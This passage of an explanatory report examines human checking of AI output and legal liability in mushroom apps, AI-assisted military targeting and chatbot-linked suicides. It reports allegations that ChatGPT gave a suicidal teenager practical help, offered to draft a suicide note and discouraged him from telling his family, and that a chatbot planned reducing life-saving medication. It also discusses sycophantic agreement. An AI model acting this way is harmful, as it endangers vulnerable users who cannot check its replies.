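The evidence on the power to refuse is weaker, because none of these experiments had a commander waiting for an approval. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, people declined to answer somewhat more often when a wrong answer cost them more money than no answer, which suggests that incentives matter. An army that judges its reviewers by the number of targets they approve gives them the opposite incentive.

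People who check an AI system's output need feedback that includes its failures. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study first saw ten correct suggestions, which taught them that the system was reliable shortly before it began making errors. People can learn the same thing from ordinary use of a fairly good tool, because its errors are rare. AuntMinnieEurope recommends training readers on common AI failures and on cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

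### The forager, the officer and the person in crisis

A forager has plenty of time and loses only a meal by refusing to eat a mushroom. The gills, a spore print or an expert can provide independent information, though a beginner may not know how to interpret the first two. Feedback is the weak point because it comes mostly from meals that went well. Foragers are also free to ignore good advice, as the Doubao user did, by the company's account.

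A military reviewer is usually better trained but has less freedom to check or reject a recommendation. The evidence may come from the same file as the recommendation, a superior sets the pace, and a refusal can delay an operation. Reviewers get little feedback on mistaken identifications because the people who could correct them may be dead. An army could improve all four conditions because it decides how its reviewers work.

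A person in a suicidal crisis is the least able to check a chatbot's reply, because they have to judge it in the state of mind that led them to write to it, often alone and late at night. If they have kept the chats secret, nobody can offer a second opinion. Rejecting the reply may feel like losing a friend, and a harmful reply that agrees with them may feel kind. Someone else has to check, as Adam Raine seems to have hoped someone would when he wanted to leave a sign of his plans.

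### Person, machine or both?

People also make mistakes without machines, so a fair comparison needs results for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small difference of 0.23 standard deviations (published abstract, in The Living Library's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*). This loss appeared in tasks that involved a decision. Combinations did better than either alone when the person was better than the machine. When the machine was better, they did worse than the machine alone, probably because a less accurate person overrules the machine when it is right.

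This standard is demanding because a person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This happened in Everett and colleagues' trial of 70 American doctors, who scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87%. The second opinion improved the doctors' final diagnoses and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

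Chanda and colleagues' counts show a similar pattern. Their model was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), so doctors would have done better by copying its every answer than they did by using their own judgment (82.6%).

These studies don't show that a mushroom app or a targeting system would do better without a person. The models in the studies worked from questions and cases that contained the relevant facts, whereas in Minab the record itself was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining humans and AI helps when the humans are more accurate, as human analysts were when compared with Maven in the 2024 tests.

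A highly accurate AI system may not help an untrained user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess, using either a language model or whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the group without them. They were also no better than that group at deciding whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

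Part of the trouble was that users left out relevant information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, and newer models may ask better questions. But even these models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, so many users had a correct answer and didn't use it. Only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

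## Who has been held responsible?

Almost nobody has been held responsible so far. Character.AI and Google settled the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death before it reached a jury. No maker of a mushroom app is known to have paid a poisoned customer, and the United States has not announced any punishment for the strike in Minab. The obstacles differ by field. A family suing a chatbot company has to defeat several legal defences before a jury sees the chat logs. A poisoned forager has to overcome a 1991 ruling about a mushroom book, and relatives of people killed in an American airstrike usually can't sue.

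### Is a chatbot a product?

The first important ruling came in a suit against Character.AI by Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the suit. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not rule on why Setzer died.

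What the family had to prove depended on whether the app was a product. Under strict product liability, a company has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. If a chatbot is a service, the family has to prove that the company was careless (negligence). Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

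Conway took a middle position, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

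The law professor Eric Goldman criticized this distinction in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is partly right. A missing age check is easy to separate from a character's words, because it would be a defect whatever the character wrote. Sycophancy is much harder to classify, because it results from a company's training choices, which look like design, but users encounter it only as words.

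OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal. If the court agrees, the families can still pursue their negligence claims, but they will have to show what a reasonably careful company would have done differently.

If ChatGPT is a product, California law offers two main ways to prove that its design was defective. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury can also find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, so it matters whether a safer alternative existed. The Raines allege that OpenAI had such an alternative in its technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, Bloomberg Government reported.

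Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a defective component. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model began at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. Goldman fears that any company supplying a model for someone else's chatbot could now be liable for whatever that chatbot does. The ruling may be narrower than that, because it relied on Google's alleged involvement in this app.

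### Is its output protected speech?

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Courthouse News reported that the company cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the conservative think tank AEI, points out that the company had many such precedents.

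Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis cursory. Goldman thought the output was obviously speech, since speech consists of words strung together, and wrote that it would have been more useful for the judge to ask who was speaking.

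A chatbot's replies are probably speech of some kind, as the critics say, but American courts don't protect all speech about suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. Minnesota's supreme court ruled in 2014 that the state could punish people for assisting a suicide, even with words, but not for merely encouraging one. By that standard, ChatGPT's alleged practical help to Adam Raine would be harder to defend than the "come home" message that Setzer received. Unlike a song, which has the same words for every listener, ChatGPT was also answering a boy who had told it he was suicidal.

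A separate 1996 law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but not for content they helped create or develop. A chatbot composes its own replies, so the law seems unlikely to protect the company that made it, and Character.AI didn't rely on this defence when it asked Conway to dismiss the case. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated text, but his remark was not a ruling. The defence might be stronger for the replies that Setzer allegedly rewrote himself.

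### Does a suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts have long tended to treat suicide as a free act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and a death. But a defendant may be liable for causing a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, or for failing in a duty to protect someone in its care, such as a hospital's duty to a patient or a prison's to an inmate.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court refused to impose that duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man, because they weren't professional therapists. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT isn't one either. But the court mainly considered whether the pastors were at fault for failing to refer him to a professional, and the Raines also allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from leaving a sign for his family to find. The precedent would help OpenAI more in a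 case like Alice Carrier's, if her family's argument is mainly that ChatGPT failed to intervene.

Four of the suits filed in November 2025 also invoke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Breaking such a law can itself count as negligence. The families will have serious difficulty showing that OpenAI acted deliberately, since it had trained its models to discourage self-harm. Zane Shamblin's parents also allege involuntary manslaughter, which doesn't require an intent to kill.

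OpenAI would have trouble claiming that nobody could have foreseen the risk, because it had been training models to handle conversations about self-harm since early 2023. Whether the harm was foreseeable is more open to dispute when a user attacks someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

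### A settlement, and 33 suits without a verdict

Garcia's case never reached trial because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) called it a landmark. The parties did not announce the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies paid or whether they feared losing. Other lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, but other judges don't have to follow it, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

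*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of the largest group of cases. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered that one judge handle 12 suits against OpenAI together. He recorded in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and the bank suing on behalf of the estate of the woman whose son killed her opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, probably including one that Murphy left out because he had no evidence of proper notice.

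One judge manages the shared evidence and legal questions, but the suits remain separate, and each family has to prove what happened to its own relative. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the next families, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay.

The San Francisco Focal reported that the group reached 33 suits in December, by which time Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge. None of them appears to have gone to trial. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, no court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for their son's death.

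A federal case could produce an answer sooner. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He said the state cases might not settle the federal one, because a company may know different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk to other people.

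### States as plaintiffs

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and cites Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors, according to the ABA Journal (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. OpenAI responded that it was adding safeguards for minors.

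Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read the chats between ChatGPT and the Florida State gunman. It was still under way in June, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. A criminal case would need stronger proof than a lawsuit and, for most serious crimes, evidence of what people at the company knew or intended.

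The eight states that sued in October mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Their evidence includes the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and a promise of computing power for safety research that it allegedly didn't keep, according to Bernard and Hendrix. To win a penalty for deceptive marketing, a state generally has to prove that the company's statements were misleading. It doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. But the penalties normally go to the state, and a victory would not establish what happened to Raine or Mathias Habib.

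### What the new laws require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. ChatGPT arguably fits the law's definition, although OpenAI doesn't market it as a companion.

The law requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexual content for minors. A person harmed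 by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs.

These duties would have changed little in the best-known cases. Setzer already saw a notice that the characters' words were invented, and he reportedly knew that Dany wasn't a person. In March 2025 Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, so a reminder every three hours would have reached him about once a day, if OpenAI had known his age. The suicide procedure is more useful, but ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Raine to seek help and still allegedly offered to draft a suicide note. Perhaps the right to sue will matter most, because it gives families a claim that doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

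From July 2027, operators must also report annually how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret without a count of the cases that warranted a referral.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. AB 316, another California law that took effect in January 2026, stops a company from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability. New York has required companion chatbots to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

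Federal regulators have sought information but have not yet imposed comparable duties. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure and test their chatbots' effects on children, according to *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raines' lawyers.

### From a mushroom book to a mushroom app

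In 1988 two Californians foraging for mushrooms relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which ones were safe to eat. Both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, and lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that strict liability applies to the physical book but not to the ideas in it. It also found that a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts.

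This looks like a bad precedent for someone poisoned after using an app, but the court left three openings.

The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It reasoned that a chart is like a compass, while the guide was like a book about how to use one. An app that responds to a forager's photograph with "edible" seems closer to the compass. The judges also mentioned that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

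Also, Putnam had bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher and hadn't written or edited it. An app's developer chooses the list of species, the training data and the minimum score for giving an answer, so it can't claim to have passed on somebody else's work. Neither can a publisher that generates a foraging guide with AI and sells it. Amazon, as the retailer, could more plausibly claim that.

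Finally, a publisher can take on a duty by guaranteeing that a book is accurate. App listings that promise instant answers about safety come close to such a guarantee, but some also carry warnings. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable customer would believe the promise or the warning.

Under Conway's distinction in Garcia's case, a poisoned forager would have a stronger claim over the app's design than over the wrong name it displayed. The forager could argue that the app should have asked for a photograph of the gills or declined to rate edibility. A chatbot that warned the user is easier to defend. If Doubao replied as its owner says it did, the user ate the mushrooms against its advice, which in many places would reduce or defeat a claim. In California, for example, a jury divides the blame. If a forager lost $300,000 and the jury held the forager 70% responsible, the developer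 would pay $90,000.

The closest pending cases concern medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's dangerous advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot planned how she should reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepts that OpenAI can be liable for ChatGPT's personal medical advice, it would be hard to explain why advice about a particular mushroom is different.

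European law is similarly uncertain. In 2021, after a reader hurt herself by following a newspaper's health tip about horseradish, the EU's top court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. A new directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products but does not treat information as one. A mushroom app is software that supplies information, so courts will have to decide whether a false "edible" label is a defect in the software or only information.

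### When is a mistaken strike a crime?

An army has to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. This rule appears in a treaty the United States hasn't joined, but according to Just Security, it also binds the country as customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. In Minab, the target was a fixed building, and ordinary satellite images showed it was a school, so it is hard to argue that a proper check wasn't feasible. If attackers are unsure whether an army is using a school for military purposes, they have to presume the school is civilian.

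Failing to check a target can break the law of war without being a war crime. The state is responsible for the breach, but a war crime requires a person who acted with a guilty state of mind. American doctrine also allows for mistakes when a commander's belief about the target was reasonable and in good faith. The US government says it never intentionally targets civilians.

In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission, which is independent of both governments, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the mission can't convict or punish anyone.

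Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (March 2026) argued that the strike could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". It concluded that the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. It called for investigators to consider whether anyone had acted deliberately or recklessly, either of which Human Rights Watch regards as enough for a war crime.

The bar is higher in Just Security's analysis. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects, and by default requires intent and knowledge. On this view, even gross negligence is not enough, and a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short. The United States is not a member of the court in any case.

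The two views differ mainly over recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The later report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence could matter a great deal. A specific warning about this building would support a charge of recklessness, but general notices would be much weaker evidence because they wouldn't show that anyone had recognised the danger to a school. Just Security also asks whether anyone looked at the damage from the first missile before the others hit.

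If those facts remain uncertain, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic. It requires proof that a service member knew or should have known of a duty and failed to carry it out, even if only through negligence. Prosecutors would still have to identify that person. One agency supplied the record, an analyst's correction never reached the official database, and officers at Central Command produced the coordinates. A lawyer who reviewed the target using the same record would not have seen the error. When this many people contribute to a mistake, an institution can be clearly at fault even if there is no obvious person to charge.

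The US has seldom prosecuted anyone for a mistaken strike. After the attack on an Afghan hospital in 2015, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime. It punished nobody for the strike in Kabul in 2021. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others.

No discipline or charges are publicly known for the Minab strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen senators asked in July for an unclassified account within a week. The senators wrote that the strike was the US military's worst incident of civilian casualties since 1991 if Iran's death toll was right. A Pentagon official answered that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Brad Cooper had called the investigation complex because the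 school was on an active cruise missile base. That could explain why the area was a target, but it wouldn't make a separately fenced school a lawful target.

### Who pays?

In chatbot cases, the company may pay if the family has a lawyer and the chat logs and can wait several years. Some companies will pay before a verdict, as the settlement with Garcia shows. Patients, their insurers and public health systems have apparently paid the costs of poisonings so far. Many victims recover, which makes a claim worth less, and few seem to have kept the app's answer.

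After a military strike, the government largely decides whether to pay compensation. American law bars most claims over combat, and it has also protected the makers of military software. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the appeals court that had decided the mushroom case rejected both claims. That precedent would probably also block claims by the Minab families against Palantir or Anthropic, even if they could prove that the software contributed. Google, by contrast, had to face legal claims over its alleged part in Character.AI.

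Governments do sometimes pay without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed on the airliner, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who hadn't. If those rates applied to the 157 people whom Airwars identified in Minab, and all 34 adults had earned a wage, the total would be:

123 × $150,000 + 34 × $300,000 = $28.65 million

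After the Afghan hospital strike, the Pentagon offered families about $6,000 for each death. At that rate, payments for Minab would total $942,000. Such payments vary widely because they depend more on politics than on any legal scale. Human Rights Watch argues that the United States owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, but the US government has not publicly offered the Minab families anything.
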